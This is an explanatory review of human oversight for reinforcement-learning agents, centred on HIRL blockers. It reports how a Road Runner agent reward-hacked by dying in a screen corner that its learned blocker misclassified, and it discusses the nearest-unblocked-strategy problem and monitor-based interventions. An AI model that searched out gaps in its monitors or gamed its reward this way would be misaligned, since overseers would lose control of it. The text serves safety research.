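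## Why did a blocker that worked early in training fail later?

In Road Runner, the Coyote chases the player along a road, and the player scores points by eating birdseed and knocking the Coyote out. Saunders and colleagues counted a lost life on the first level as a catastrophe. Even a beginner can avoid this, because the main way to lose a life there is to touch the Coyote, and the player can run away. But an agent can score more by dying than by finishing the level, so the game's reward favored the deaths that the Blocker was meant to prevent.

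### Points for dying

A player who dies at a precise moment has to repeat part of Level 1. An agent that has mastered Level 1 collects points there quickly, while Level 2 takes a long time to learn, so the agent repeatedly dies and replays Level 1. Saunders and colleagues called this the *score exploit*. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), which used records of human play to train agents, also reports that agents in Road Runner typically reach superhuman scores through an exploit that "differs greatly from human play".

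A perfect Blocker would have prevented every death on Level 1, including those from the exploit. An early version seemed close to that for the first 16 million frames, when deaths were rare apart from a few short spikes. The death rate then rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight, which died about once every 200 frames. If the experiment had ended at 15 million frames, the Blocker would have looked like a near-success.

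Videos showed that the Blocker still stopped the usual way of dying, but the agent had found another. It kept to the upper edge of the screen, went into the right-hand corner and let the Coyote catch it there. Saunders and colleagues presumed that the Blocker misjudged this position because it looks unlike the rest of the game. In preliminary experiments, the agent had found different gaps in an earlier Blocker.

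### Twenty minutes of corrections

Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the Blocker's 20,000 frames of training data, then trained it again. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. They can't have studied every frame, since 20 minutes allows only 0.06 seconds for each. They probably concentrated on frames where the network disagreed with the human's label.

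The success of correcting labels is hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation of the failure. If the Blocker failed because its training data contained no deaths in the corner, correcting labels should not have helped much, because it adds no new examples.

Both causes may have contributed. Wrong labels do the most damage where examples are scarce. Suppose the training data include 10,000 frames from the middle of the road and 50 from near the top of the screen. A hundred wrong labels in the middle would make little difference, because thousands of correct ones outweigh them, but ten near the top could determine what the network learns about that area.

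Theoretical work also explains how wrong labels create gaps that a search can find. A flexible network can reproduce every label in its training data, including the wrong ones, and it then also misclassifies a small pocket of inputs around each mislabeled example. Ordinary test images rarely fall into these pockets, so the network still does well on tests. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) argues that with any amount of label noise, such pockets eventually appear everywhere as the training data grow, and that a targeted search finds them easily. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) gives conditions under which even a few wrong labels leave a whole region of inputs open to attack.

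Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed most of those conditions. Suppose a share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong at random and a classifier fits all of them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, at least a quarter of ordinary inputs then have a misclassified input nearby, provided that the number of training examples is at least

$$\frac{8N}{\eta}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta},$$

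where $N$ is the number of small balls it takes to cover all the inputs that can occur.

For images, $N$ is enormous. Paleka and Sanyal estimated that the guarantee could require $10^{784}$ examples for 784-pixel pictures of handwritten digits, although real networks become vulnerable with 50,000. The Blocker's input is larger, at 25,200 numbers. Paleka and Sanyal also found that human labelling mistakes do less harm than random ones at the same rate. The Blocker did not reproduce all its wrong labels, since looking for disagreements between its outputs and the labels found some of them. The theory makes it plausible that label errors left gaps for the agent to find, but it can't show that they caused this gap.

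A simple control would have been to retrain the Blocker on the uncorrected labels. Two networks that start from different random weights can treat unfamiliar images differently even if their training data are identical, so the second Blocker may have covered the corner by luck. The agent may also have missed, by chance, a gap that was still there. The corrections probably helped, given the twentyfold drop, but it's impossible to tell from a single repair how much of the failure came from wrong labels and how much from missing examples. Deaths did not stop entirely, so some gaps remained.

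### How trial and error finds the gap

The agent learns about the Blocker only through the screen and the reward. It gets a penalty if it proposes a fatal move that the Blocker recognizes, but if the Blocker misses the move, the agent dies, replays the level and collects more points. Each death that earns points this way makes similar deaths more likely. Saunders and colleagues described this as a random search for *adversarial examples*, inputs that make a classifier fail. An attacker usually constructs such inputs on purpose, but here the agent found them through ordinary learning.

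This is why a low average error rate gives little comfort. Let $p_i$ be the share of the agent's attempts that use a particular way of dying, and $m_i$ the probability that the Blocker misses it. The share of attempts that get through is

$$\sum_i p_i m_i.$$

A test on the overseer's data measures this sum for the agent's attempts early in training. Further training shifts the $p_i$ towards the ways of dying with a high $m_i$.

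Suppose an agent can die in 1,000 equally common ways, and the Blocker stops 999 of them but always misses one. At first, 0.1% of fatal attempts get through. If each round of training doubles the odds that the agent uses the missed way, that way makes up about half of all fatal attempts after ten rounds and 99.9% after twenty, even though the Blocker hasn't changed and still stops the other 999.

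A rare gap in the blocker mainly takes the agent longer to find. If an agent attempted to die only a tenth as often as the unprotected agent actually died, it would still make about 8,000 attempts in 16 million frames, and about eight of them would use the way of dying that the blocker misses. The real exploit required the agent to travel along the top of the screen and then wait. Random exploration produces that sequence less often, which may be why the exploit took so long to appear.

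Errors without a pattern would be much less useful to the agent. If the Blocker missed one attempt in 1,000 by chance, the agent would receive 999 penalties for every success, whichever way of dying it tried. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) supports this distinction in language models. It found that a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it holds up, because models learn to exploit errors that follow a pattern. It also found that random errors do less harm at equal or lower accuracy.

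Ordinary distributional shift can also make a Blocker fail, but the agent gains nothing from the resulting errors unless they happen to pay.

The failed Road Runner run seems to contain both kinds of error. Before the agent found the corner, its reward fell when deaths spiked, so learning worked against those deaths. It then earned points by dying in the corner, so learning made those deaths more frequent. More varied training data would help with both problems, but an agent rewarded for errors will keep searching for whatever the new data leave out. Red teaming, in which people look for these gaps themselves, helps only if they find them before the agent does.

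### Banning one strategy leaves the next

Evans called the failure an example of the *nearest unblocked strategy*. If developers forbid one undesirable way of earning reward, the agent may switch to a similar one that the ban doesn't cover. The score exploit is also *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers did not intend. A human can block a known hack, but an imperfect Blocker leaves other versions of it available.

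The term "nearest unblocked strategy" comes from Arbital, a website that explained technical ideas. Its article of that name describes a hypothetical AI system whose goal is to make people happy. When the system starts planning to give people heroin, its programmers add a penalty for that. The system switches to cocaine, and they ban that too. It then considers inventing a drug that isn't on the list, paying people to administer heroin, and running an advertising campaign for it. Each ban seems to work until the system becomes capable enough to consider more options.

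Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) refers readers to the Arbital page in *The AI Alignment Problem*, the notes to a talk at Stanford in May 2016. The talk used the heroin example, 14 months before the HIRL paper. A comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post on the same problem, describes a much older practical case: Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program for finding strategies in a naval wargame. The rules changed several times to exclude Eurisko's strategies, and each time it found similar ones.

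The post discusses whether a system could learn the general rule behind a series of bans. A cleaning robot breaks a white vase, so its owner forbids breaking white vases. It then breaks a blue one, so the owner forbids that too, and so on. Ideally, the robot would infer from a few bans that it shouldn't break any vases. A Blocker is meant to generalize in this way from the overseer's examples.

One commenter was optimistic about this because neural networks tend to learn simple rules first, and "don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases". Another replied that the argument fails when the wrong rule is simpler. In Road Runner, a rule such as "block this move if the Coyote is close behind on the road" might fit nearly all the examples and be easier to learn than a rule that covers every possible death.

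The word "nearest" can mislead people who test a Blocker, because it can refer to effect or appearance. The death in the corner let the agent replay Level 1 for points, as the old exploit did, but it looked very different. A Blocker classifies actions by appearance, so it may be most likely to catch slight variations on a familiar death. Testers who tried only those variations would probably have missed the death in the corner.

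Another remedy is to remove the reward for the forbidden behaviour. A commenter on the Arbital page thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system that maximizes a goal and excludes bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty, because such a design looks doomed. HIRL had roughly this design in Road Runner, where the score rewarded deaths that the Blocker was supposed to prevent. In *AI Alignment*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's transcript of the Stanford talk, Yudkowsky argued that a system's normal operation should never include a search for ways to defeat its safeguards, even if its designers expect the search to find nothing.

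In Road Runner, the researchers could have given the agent no further reward after its first death. The agent might still have died occasionally because of a gap in the Blocker, but it would have gained nothing by doing so. This change is easy to make in a game with a well-known exploit, but in a less familiar task the designers may not discover that a catastrophe increases the agent's reward until the agent has already caused one.

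### Why Pong held

The Pong Blocker kept working even against the catastrophe-seeking agent. That agent was already in the habit of attempting catastrophes when it encountered the Blocker, but succeeding no longer earned it extra reward, so it had less to gain than the Road Runner agent.

The Pong agent also had fewer options than the Road Runner agent. According to Arbital, the nearest unblocked strategy problem arises in domains too complicated for people to check every alternative. In Tic-Tac-Toe, a programmer can forbid the centre square and verify that no other square serves the same purpose. Pong's forbidden zone is almost as simple because only the paddle's height and the proposed move matter, but in Road Runner the danger depends on where both characters are. If the screen were a grid of 20 by 20 squares, a paddle that only moves up and down would have 20 possible positions. Two characters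 would have 160,000 combinations of positions, eight times the number of frames in the Blocker's training data.

| Game | What the Blocker has to recognize | Does the catastrophe earn points? | Did the Blocker let any through? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle moving down near the zone | No | No |
| Space Invaders | A shot that would hit a barrier | Not directly | No |
| Road Runner | Any move that leads to a death on Level 1 | Yes, if the timing is right | Yes |

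Road Runner differs from the other two games in both the variety of its catastrophes and the reward for causing them, so comparing the games can't fully separate the effects of these two factors. The early spikes in deaths are some evidence that variety alone was enough to cause errors, because the Blocker missed those deaths even though the agent lost points by dying. The agent then learned to repeat one of the errors because it was rewarded for doing so. A cleaner test would reward a Pong agent for entering the zone while the Blocker was active, or remove the reward for dying in Road Runner.

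Driving is more like Road Runner in both respects. Cars can collide in many ways, and a car rewarded for speed can get more reward from risky manoeuvres that its Blocker fails to recognize.

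## How much human time does a reliable blocker need?

A Blocker for a game like Road Runner needs examples of many different deaths, and someone has to watch the agent until it has attempted each kind. The 4.5 hours of oversight per game were enough because the agents attempted catastrophes early and often. Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human time would be needed if agents did not do this, and concluded that their version of HIRL would not scale to harder games.

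### What one example costs

The overseer judges every action the agent proposes, so the total time $C$ is the time per judgment multiplied by the number of actions. Most of those actions are safe, but the Blocker also needs a certain number of catastrophic ones. It therefore helps to split the number of actions into two factors:

$$C = t \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t$ is the time per label, $\rho$ is the number of actions the overseer watches for each catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, a label took 0.8 seconds, one action in 166 was catastrophic, and the Blocker learned from 120 catastrophic examples:

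$$0.8 \times 166 \times 120 = 15{,}936 \text{ seconds} \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}.$$

Each catastrophic example therefore cost 133 seconds, nearly all of it spent watching safe moves.

Halving any of the three factors halves the total, but some are easier to reduce than others. Saunders and colleagues put the minimum for $t$ at about 0.1 seconds because people can't react faster, so quicker labelling could reduce the total at most eightfold. The Blocker will always need a fair number of catastrophic examples. The ratio $\rho$ varies most, because it depends on how the agent behaves.

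### A safer agent makes its Blocker more expensive

After about 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and $\rho$ rose from 166 to around 100,000. Suppose the researchers had started with an agent that already avoided the zone, perhaps from training in a similar game. Collecting the same 120 examples would then have taken

$$0.8 \times 100{,}000 \times 120 = 9{,}600{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 110 \text{ days}.$$

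That figure assumes someone watches around the clock. At eight hours a day, training the Blocker to keep the paddle away from the bottom of the screen would take 333 days.

Training a Blocker therefore takes the most human time with the agent that needs one least. That agent may still need a Blocker, because caution learned in one environment may not carry over to another. HIRL also makes examples rarer, because it penalizes the agent for each blocked action and the agent learns to avoid those actions. More efficient learning algorithms can make this worse, because although the agent may reach all the dangers sooner, it also learns to avoid them sooner.

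In Space Invaders, the agent normally starts on the left. Once the overseer had blocked its shots at the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties, and for many episodes it never went under the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting examples of shots at all three barriers this way would take 70 hours. To avoid this, they started some episodes in the centre and some on the right, then returned to the normal start once oversight ended.

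*Look Before You Leap* describes a more direct solution. During oversight, the researchers hid the penalty for catastrophes from the agent so that it wouldn't learn to avoid obstacles, and they sometimes started it next to one. The person only had to recognize an obstacle, which took about 0.1 seconds per label. Oversight lasted about three hours for moving a puck or a robot arm and about five hours for a simulated four-legged walker. Three hours at that speed gives 108,000 labels, over five times as many as in Pong. Both methods are much easier to use in a simulator, since nobody would train a real car by starting it one metre from a pedestrian or hiding the penalty for hitting one.

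### A year of Montezuma's Revenge

Other catastrophes require many hours of human oversight because the agent takes so long to reach them. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a large set of rooms, many with ledges. Suppose walking off a ledge and dying counts as a catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues thought that the agents of 2017 might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and that overseeing them would take a person at least a year.

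They gave no labelling speed or working hours for this estimate. With 2,000 working hours a year, the possibilities are:

| What the overseer judges | 0.1 seconds per label | 0.8 seconds per label |
|---|---|---|
| Every frame | 2,800 hours (1.4 years) | 22,000 hours (11 years) |
| Every fourth frame | 700 hours (4 months) | 5,600 hours (2.8 years) |

The estimate of "at least a year" is about right for someone who judges every frame at the fastest possible speed, but far too low at the speed measured in Pong. The four-month figure assumes that the agent chooses an action only every fourth frame, but it still requires the overseer to make ten decisions a second for the whole working day. Several overseers could finish sooner by sharing the work, though the total hours would be the same.

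### The cost of checking

The formula gives the human time needed to collect a certain number of catastrophes, but not the number that makes a Blocker reliable. For Pong, 120 catastrophes were enough. Road Runner had about as many labelled frames as Pong (20,000), but its Blocker was still unreliable.

The overseer also needs fresh examples to test the finished Blocker. If it stops all of $n$ new catastrophes, one can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about $3/n$ of similar ones. At Pong's price of 133 seconds per example, testing alone would take this long:

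| Miss rate to rule out | Catastrophes needed, with no misses | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 11 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 111 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,107 hours |

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) made the same point about whole agents in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. If one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles, a car maker must test-drive the car at least that far, with a human behind the wheel, to be reasonably confident that it is worth deploying.

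### Going looking for failures

Saunders and colleagues suggested lowering $\rho$ by seeking out catastrophes, and Uesato and colleagues developed a way to do that. A well-trained agent fails too rarely to reveal its weak points, so they used records from earlier in its training, when it failed often. They trained a network on these records to predict the probability of failure from any starting situation. To test the final agent, they generated many starting situations, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

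In a car-racing simulator, where hitting a wall counted as a failure, random testing needed about 1,000 episodes to find a failure and the guided search needed five. For a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet, random testing needed 110,000 episodes and the guided search needed 33. The guided search for the humanoid took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the network, compared with 77 hours for random testing.

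If a similar search made the cautious Pong agent's attempts at catastrophic actions 200 times more common, the 110 days of labelling would shrink to about 13 hours. This estimate is rough because Uesato and colleagues counted failed episodes, whereas a Blocker needs labels for single actions.

Estimating how often an agent fails is harder than finding one failure, because the search has to cover every kind of failure. Uesato and colleagues' search favours dangerous situations, so they weighted each failure to reflect how often its starting situation normally occurs. To get reliably within a factor of three of the true failure rate, they needed 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for the car and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are large, but far smaller than those for finding a single failure.

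The search works only if weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. In Road Runner, the agent discovered its deadly corner after 16 million frames, so a network trained on early deaths might not have directed the search there. Uesato and colleagues also tried repeating the situations in which an agent had failed during training. This usually found failures faster than random testing, but one humanoid agent had learned to handle all of those situations and still failed in others.

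Human intuition may not reliably predict where an agent will fail. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that matched average human performance at navigating 3D mazes but failed completely in some surprisingly simple ones. Someone who tested only mazes that looked difficult would have missed these failures.

### Learning more from each label

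A Blocker can also work with fewer labels if they cover more varied situations. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) combines HIRL with an agent that plans its actions using a learned model of its environment, much as in *Look Before You Leap*. The agent's successful runs then give a model-free agent a head start. A person blocks dangerous actions for up to 1,000 steps, and a Blocker takes over for the rest of about 1,200 episodes.

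The researchers compared Blockers trained on this agent with Blockers trained on an ordinary model-free agent. The task was to cross a small island without stepping into the water. In the table, "caught" means the share of dangerous actions that the Blocker recognized in a test.

| Labelled steps | Model-based agent: accuracy | Model-based agent: caught | Model-free agent: accuracy | Model-free agent: caught |
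|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78% | 100% | 57% | 98% |
| 750 | 85% | 92% | 55% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 100% | 78% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 86% | 100% |

The Blocker needed roughly half as many labels to reach a given accuracy with the model-based agent. Prakash and colleagues think this is because this agent explored more randomly, which gave the Blocker a better range of situations to learn from. The share of dangers caught is a poor measure by itself. After 500 steps, the model-free agent's Blocker caught 98% of dangers, but its other scores imply that it also blocked about four-fifths of safe actions.

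With 1,000 labelled steps, the model-based agent's Blocker caught every dangerous action in the test, but the agent still ended up in the water 22 times during training. A model-free agent with a Blocker did so 157 times. Without Blockers, the model-based agent ended up in the water 100 times and the model-free agent 188 times. In a second, smaller grid with fire instead of water, the agents with Blockers had 7 and 54 catastrophes, respectively.

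Saunders and colleagues had hoped that a model-based agent could learn to avoid dangerous actions it had never tried. These experiments don't show that, because without a Blocker the agent learned from random exploration that included real accidents, though it needed fewer of them.

Saunders and colleagues also suggested having the overseer explain what made an action catastrophic. By the formula, this could save time, because only catastrophic actions need an explanation and finding each one in Pong already takes 133 seconds. If an explanation takes another ten seconds, the total time stays about the same if the Blocker then needs 112 examples instead of 120, and falls if it needs fewer. With the cautious agent, each example takes 22 hours, so the explanation adds almost nothing. But they did not test whether explanations reduce the number of examples.

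### Taking the wheel

Researchers have since had more success with another kind of informative label, in which the person shows the agent what to do instead. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) had a person supervise a simulated car from a steering wheel, taking over when it got into trouble and driving until it was safe. Their method, HACO, trains the agent to prefer the person's actions to its own rejected ones and to need fewer takeovers, without using an ordinary reward.

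The penalty for needing help proved essential. Without it, the agent learned to drive straight for the edge of the road, because that made the person take over and the method assigned a high value to human driving.

*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo et al., 2025) presents a later method, PVP. It assigns a value of +1 to the human's action and −1 to the action the human overruled, and Q-learning then spreads these values to the states that led there. Half of every training batch comes from takeovers. When the researchers mixed all the data together instead, the car sometimes lost the ability to pull away at the start, even after several demonstrations. Intrinsic fear uses half-and-half batches for the same purpose.

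*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) presents PVP4Real, a version of PVP adapted to two real robots, one four-legged and one wheeled.

| Method and task | Human involvement | Performance afterwards, without a human |
|---|---|---|
| HACO, simulated driving | 50 minutes of watching, with the human in control for 8,316 of 30,000 steps | Reached the destination in 83% of tests, with 0.8 crashes per drive |
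| PVP, same simulator, keyboard control | Human in control for 14,600 of 40,000 steps | Reached the destination in 86% of tests, with 0.9 crashes per drive |
| PVP, driving in the game Grand Theft Auto V | 16 minutes, with the human in control for 1,200 of 20,000 steps | Learned the task |
| PVP4Real, wheeled robot in a corridor | 7 minutes of supervision | Succeeded in 85% to 100% of trials, depending on the task |

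These methods reduced the human time needed to about an hour or less for simulated driving and a few minutes for simple robot navigation. HACO's 50 minutes for 30,000 steps is 0.1 seconds per step, which is also the minimum in the Pong estimate. The supervisor could keep up because watching a car drive doesn't require a separate decision at every step.

But a driver who crashes nearly once per trip cannot replace a reliable Blocker. There were also too few robot trials to rule out rare failures. The wheeled robot failed 2 of the 20 trials with people walking around it. It passed all 20 of its emergency-stop trials, but a robot with a 14% failure rate would have about a 5% chance of doing the same.

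Even the human supervisor failed to prevent some accidents. HACO's car crashed about 30 times during training, far fewer than the roughly 2,770 crashes of an ordinary reinforcement learner with similar final performance, but still more than HIRL's goal of zero.

The results also depend on how the person intervenes. In PVP's experiments, HACO's success rate was only 14% when the person used a keyboard. PVP assumes that the person is always attentive and always demonstrates good driving. *ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, instead treats interventions as mixed in quality, because steering such a complex body remotely is hard.

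Human intervention also seems to help only above some minimum amount. *Learning from Human Driving* (2026) reports that capping intervention at 1,500 frames made a driving system significantly worse, possibly worse than the baseline it was supposed to beat. Its data typically contained 2,000 to 3,000 frames of intervention. The suggested reason is that with too few examples, the system mispredicts when a human would take over.

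### Calling the human only when needed

In all these driving experiments, the person had to watch even while the agent drove well. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), a paper on real-world driving, calls this constant attention an obstacle to large-scale use. Saunders and colleagues had proposed letting the overseer take a break whenever the agent was far from danger and in familiar territory.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, trained an agent to decide when to request an expert's help. A network predicts how likely the expert is to disagree with the agent's next action, and the agent requests help when that prediction is higher than for 95% of its own recorded actions. With 2,000 steps of expert attention, the agent reached its destination in 82% of simulated test drives, compared with 84% for the expert and 58%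 to 62% for four other methods that also learn from interventions. Two of those methods needed the expert to watch every step, so their training ended after 2,000 steps, while this agent could train for 7,700.

To prevent catastrophes, a system that asks for human help must never fail to ask when it needs it. Saunders and colleagues required the system either to block every new kind of catastrophe itself or to make sure a human is watching. Cai and colleagues show that a common approach, asking when the agent is uncertain, can fail. In one of their examples, the car ahead turned suddenly and the expert would have intervened, but the agent's uncertainty stayed too low to trigger a request.

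In *Parenting*, by Frye and Feige, the first time the agent encounters a type of surroundings, it always asks a human "parent" which of two actions is better and waits for an answer before acting. The parent can reject both. Each question halves the probability that the agent will ask again in similar surroundings. It takes about 1,000 visits on average to reach the tenth question, so the human's work grows very slowly, but the agent soon acts almost entirely without supervision in any place that looks familiar. Frye and Feige tested it in small grids, where the surroundings were just the four neighbouring squares and nothing changed while the agent waited.

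Neither of these experiments used a real person. Frye and Feige programmed the parent's answers, and Cai and colleagues used a neural network as the expert. Labels from another AI system take no human time, but someone first has to obtain a system that is safe enough to copy. This expert had learned by trial and error over 20 million steps in the simulator. When Li and colleagues trained an agent with the same algorithm, it crashed about 11,600 times in its first million steps. Outside a simulator, that many crashes would be far more expensive than having people do the labelling.

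*UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a learned intervention agent for real robots that decides when to step in, what to do instead and when to return control. Unlike HIRL's frozen Blocker, the agent keeps learning alongside the robot's policy. A person remains ready to take over if the agent fails. The agent can reduce the number of human interventions, but it saves few hours of watching as long as the person has to be ready at any moment.

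## Did other detectors and blockers of the period avoid these limits?

Intrinsic fear needs real catastrophes to learn from, and HIRL needs hours of human labels. Both may react too late, and both rely on a detector that can fail on unfamiliar inputs. Five other designs from 2016 to 2018 each eased at least one of these problems, usually by assuming access to something HIRL does not need, such as a harmless version of the catastrophe or a sensor that measures the danger directly.

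### Driving off the road on purpose

HIRL's overseer spends most of the time watching safe moves. Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2016), in *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator*, had a human produce the dangerous examples instead. They trained an agent to steer a car in the racing game Assetto Corsa from screen images alone. A human instructor deliberately alternated between good driving and driving on or beyond the edge of the road. States where the car was on the road and facing the right way got the label +1, and all others got −1. A *safety network* learned to predict these labels from two images taken half a second apart.

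While the agent practised, a *safe policy* took over the steering whenever the safety network's score fell below a threshold, and kept control until the score rose again. The safe policy was a network that imitated about two hours of human driving. No human had to watch this stage, which lasted about four days.

HIRL's Blocker replaces single actions, whereas the safety module can keep control throughout a recovery. But the module scores only the state, so it also takes control from an agent that is already steering back onto the road.

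The researchers counted accidents per epoch, a period of 15,000 frames or about 25 minutes of driving:

| Epochs | Agent starts from random weights | Agent starts from the imitation policy | Imitation policy plus safety module |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 116.6 | 67 | 47 |
| 3–12 | 104.7 | 65.3 | 46.1 |
| 12–39 | 68.5 | 68.1 | 36.1 |
| 39–120 | 41 | 44.5 | 23.3 |

Over all 120 epochs, the safety module reduced the total number of accidents by 45%, from about 6,200 to 3,400, on an empty road at a constant 50 km/h. The agent with the module still had roughly one accident per minute in the last period. By the final epochs, the agents with and without the module could both complete the track without accidents.

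The researchers did not report how many accidents happened because the safety network missed the danger and how many because the safe policy failed to recover. The safe policy is a likely cause, because it learned from a driver who was trying to avoid accidents, so its training data probably included few recoveries from the roadside. In a later version of the paper, *Toward Deep Reinforcement Learning without a Simulator*, Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2018) warned that small errors can carry an imitating agent into states outside its training data, where its behavior may be arbitrary and dangerous. The safety module hands control to the safe policy in such states. They acknowledged that an imitation policy may be a poor choice for other tasks and suggested that a physical car could stop and let a human take over.

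The experiment also gives little evidence of how the safety network handles unfamiliar inputs, because the agent practised on one of the three tracks that the network's training data came from.

### Crashing gently first

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017), Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues let their robots learn from their own crashes but tried to keep those crashes slow. A neural network uses a camera image and a planned sequence of movements to predict the probability of a collision within the next one to two seconds. A planner compares a fixed set of sequences (190 for a drone, 49 for a model car), carries out the first movement of the one with the lowest penalty, and then plans again. The penalty for a possible collision is its probability times the square of the robot's speed, so the robot can reduce it by steering away or slowing down.

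A network can confidently predict "no collision" in a place unlike any in its training data. To detect this, Kahn and colleagues trained several copies of the network, each on a different random sample of the same data, a technique called *bootstrapping*. They also used *dropout*, which switches off random units in each copy. The copies tend to agree where examples are plentiful and disagree where they are scarce. The method adds this disagreement to the prediction:

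$$\tilde P = L(m + k\sigma), \qquad L(y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-y}}.$$

Here $m$ is the average of the copies' raw outputs, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $k$ sets how cautious the robot is. The function $L$ turns a raw output into a probability.

Suppose $m = -3$ and $k = 1$. In a familiar corridor, where $\sigma = 0.2$, the estimated risk is about 6%. In an unfamiliar one, where $\sigma = 3$, it is 50%, although the average prediction is the same. The robot would have to slow to about a third of its speed to have the same collision cost as in the familiar corridor.

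In a simulation with a single obstacle, drones that took uncertainty into account crashed at lower speeds during training. The researchers replaced $\sigma$ with a constant to check whether any extra caution would have had the same effect. Small constants did not improve safety, and a large one improved it but made the drone much worse at its task. Raising the penalty for collisions without considering uncertainty did not help either. This is good evidence that the disagreement between copies carried information about the surroundings.

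The results on real robots were less clear. The drone crashed substantially less often but took longer to approach its target speed. With the model car, the method reduced crashes above 0.6 metres per second by 13%, but the researchers ran each version only twice. After about 15 minutes of driving experience, the car avoided collisions in almost 70% of its runs, with or without the uncertainty estimate.

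The method avoids the need for catastrophes only if the system can learn the same thing from a harmless version. This is possible for a model car, which can bump into a wall at walking pace, but not for a real car learning to avoid pedestrians, which it should not hit at any speed.

Using disagreement among copies of a network to detect danger also depends on the copies disagreeing when they should. McAllister, Kahn and colleagues tested this with data from a model car in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (2018). They trained collision predictors in one building and tested them in another with different corridors, floors and walls. Whenever a predictor signalled danger, the researchers assumed that a human stepped in and prevented the crash. If the car drove itself half the time, a single network averted 85.3% of crashes and a group of bootstrapped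 networks averted 89.6%. If it drove itself 90% of the time, the figures fell to 50.7% and 65.2%. The disagreement signal helped most when human help was scarce, but about a third of the crashes still happened in that case.

### Learning from takeovers

*Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), from Baidu and the City University of Hong Kong, applied human intervention to drones. A human took over the controls whenever a crash seemed likely. The agent received a penalty of 5 for every step under human control, which taught it to avoid situations that led to takeovers. The most it could earn in a step was 7, by flying straight toward the goal at 0.2 metres per second. It also learned to imitate what the human did during takeovers.

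Unlike HIRL, this method is meant to produce a drone that can fly safely by itself, so the drone has no detector after training. The penalty also lowers the value of the moves that led to a takeover, so the agent can learn to turn away early. The researchers observed that it kept further from obstacles than an ordinary reinforcement learner.

For the simulated experiments, Wang and colleagues replaced the human with a program. They first had people guard an imperfect drone and recorded 50,000 frames, labelled by whether the person intervened. A decision-tree model learned to predict these interventions, much as HIRL's Blocker does. But the decision-tree model received the drone's tilt, its velocity and the exact positions of the ten nearest obstacles, while the Blocker has to work from an image. A path planner with a complete map supplied the corrective actions.

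The simulated overseer prevented about 95% of collisions. The researchers discarded the episodes with the remaining 5%, so the agent never learned from a collision, although some collisions did occur. They trained agents in 90 random obstacle courses and tested them in ten others without an overseer:

| Training method | Flights ending in a collision |
|---|---|
| Imitating recorded expert flights | 40% |
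| DAgger (imitation, with expert labels for the states the agent itself reaches) | 24% |
| PPO, with a penalty for collisions | 22.5% |
| Penalty for takeovers, without imitation | 42% |
| Penalty for takeovers, with imitation | 0% |

The agent that received only the penalty did acceptably while the overseer was present but crashed often when it was absent. Its training rule skipped the steps the overseer controlled, so the agent never learned to fly where the overseer always took over. An agent trained behind a HIRL Blocker could have the same weakness if someone removed the Blocker, since it too would lack experience beyond the point of intervention.

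The 0% result comes from 50 flights, five in each of ten new courses. An agent that crashed in 5% of flights would have about an 8% chance of completing all 50 without a collision. The new courses rearranged the same kinds of walls and buckets used in the training courses, so the tests included no unfamiliar kinds of obstacles.

Wang and colleagues then trained a real drone to fly between foam pillars. They started with a policy from the simulator and adjusted it using 100,000 frames of expert flying, or nearly three hours at ten frames a second. Takeovers became much rarer with training but remained more common than in simulation, where they fell below 1% of steps. The researchers blamed noisy sensors and delays of up to 0.4 seconds. They considered it too dangerous to test the real drone without a human ready to intervene, so whether it could fly safely alone remains unknown.

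### Writing the rule down

The methods so far all learn from examples of danger. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) instead has engineers state the danger as a formal rule. They write the rule in *temporal logic*, a precise language for statements about time, such as "the tank never overflows" or "an open valve stays open for at least three seconds". They also supply an *abstraction*, a simplified model that covers everything the environment might do. A program computes a *shield* from the rule and the abstraction before the agent takes its first action.

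The program treats safety as a game between the agent and its environment. The environment may do anything the abstraction allows, and the agent loses if the rule is ever broken. The program finds every state from which the agent can keep the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows only actions certain to keep the agent within these states. The shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses or replace a forbidden action after it chooses.

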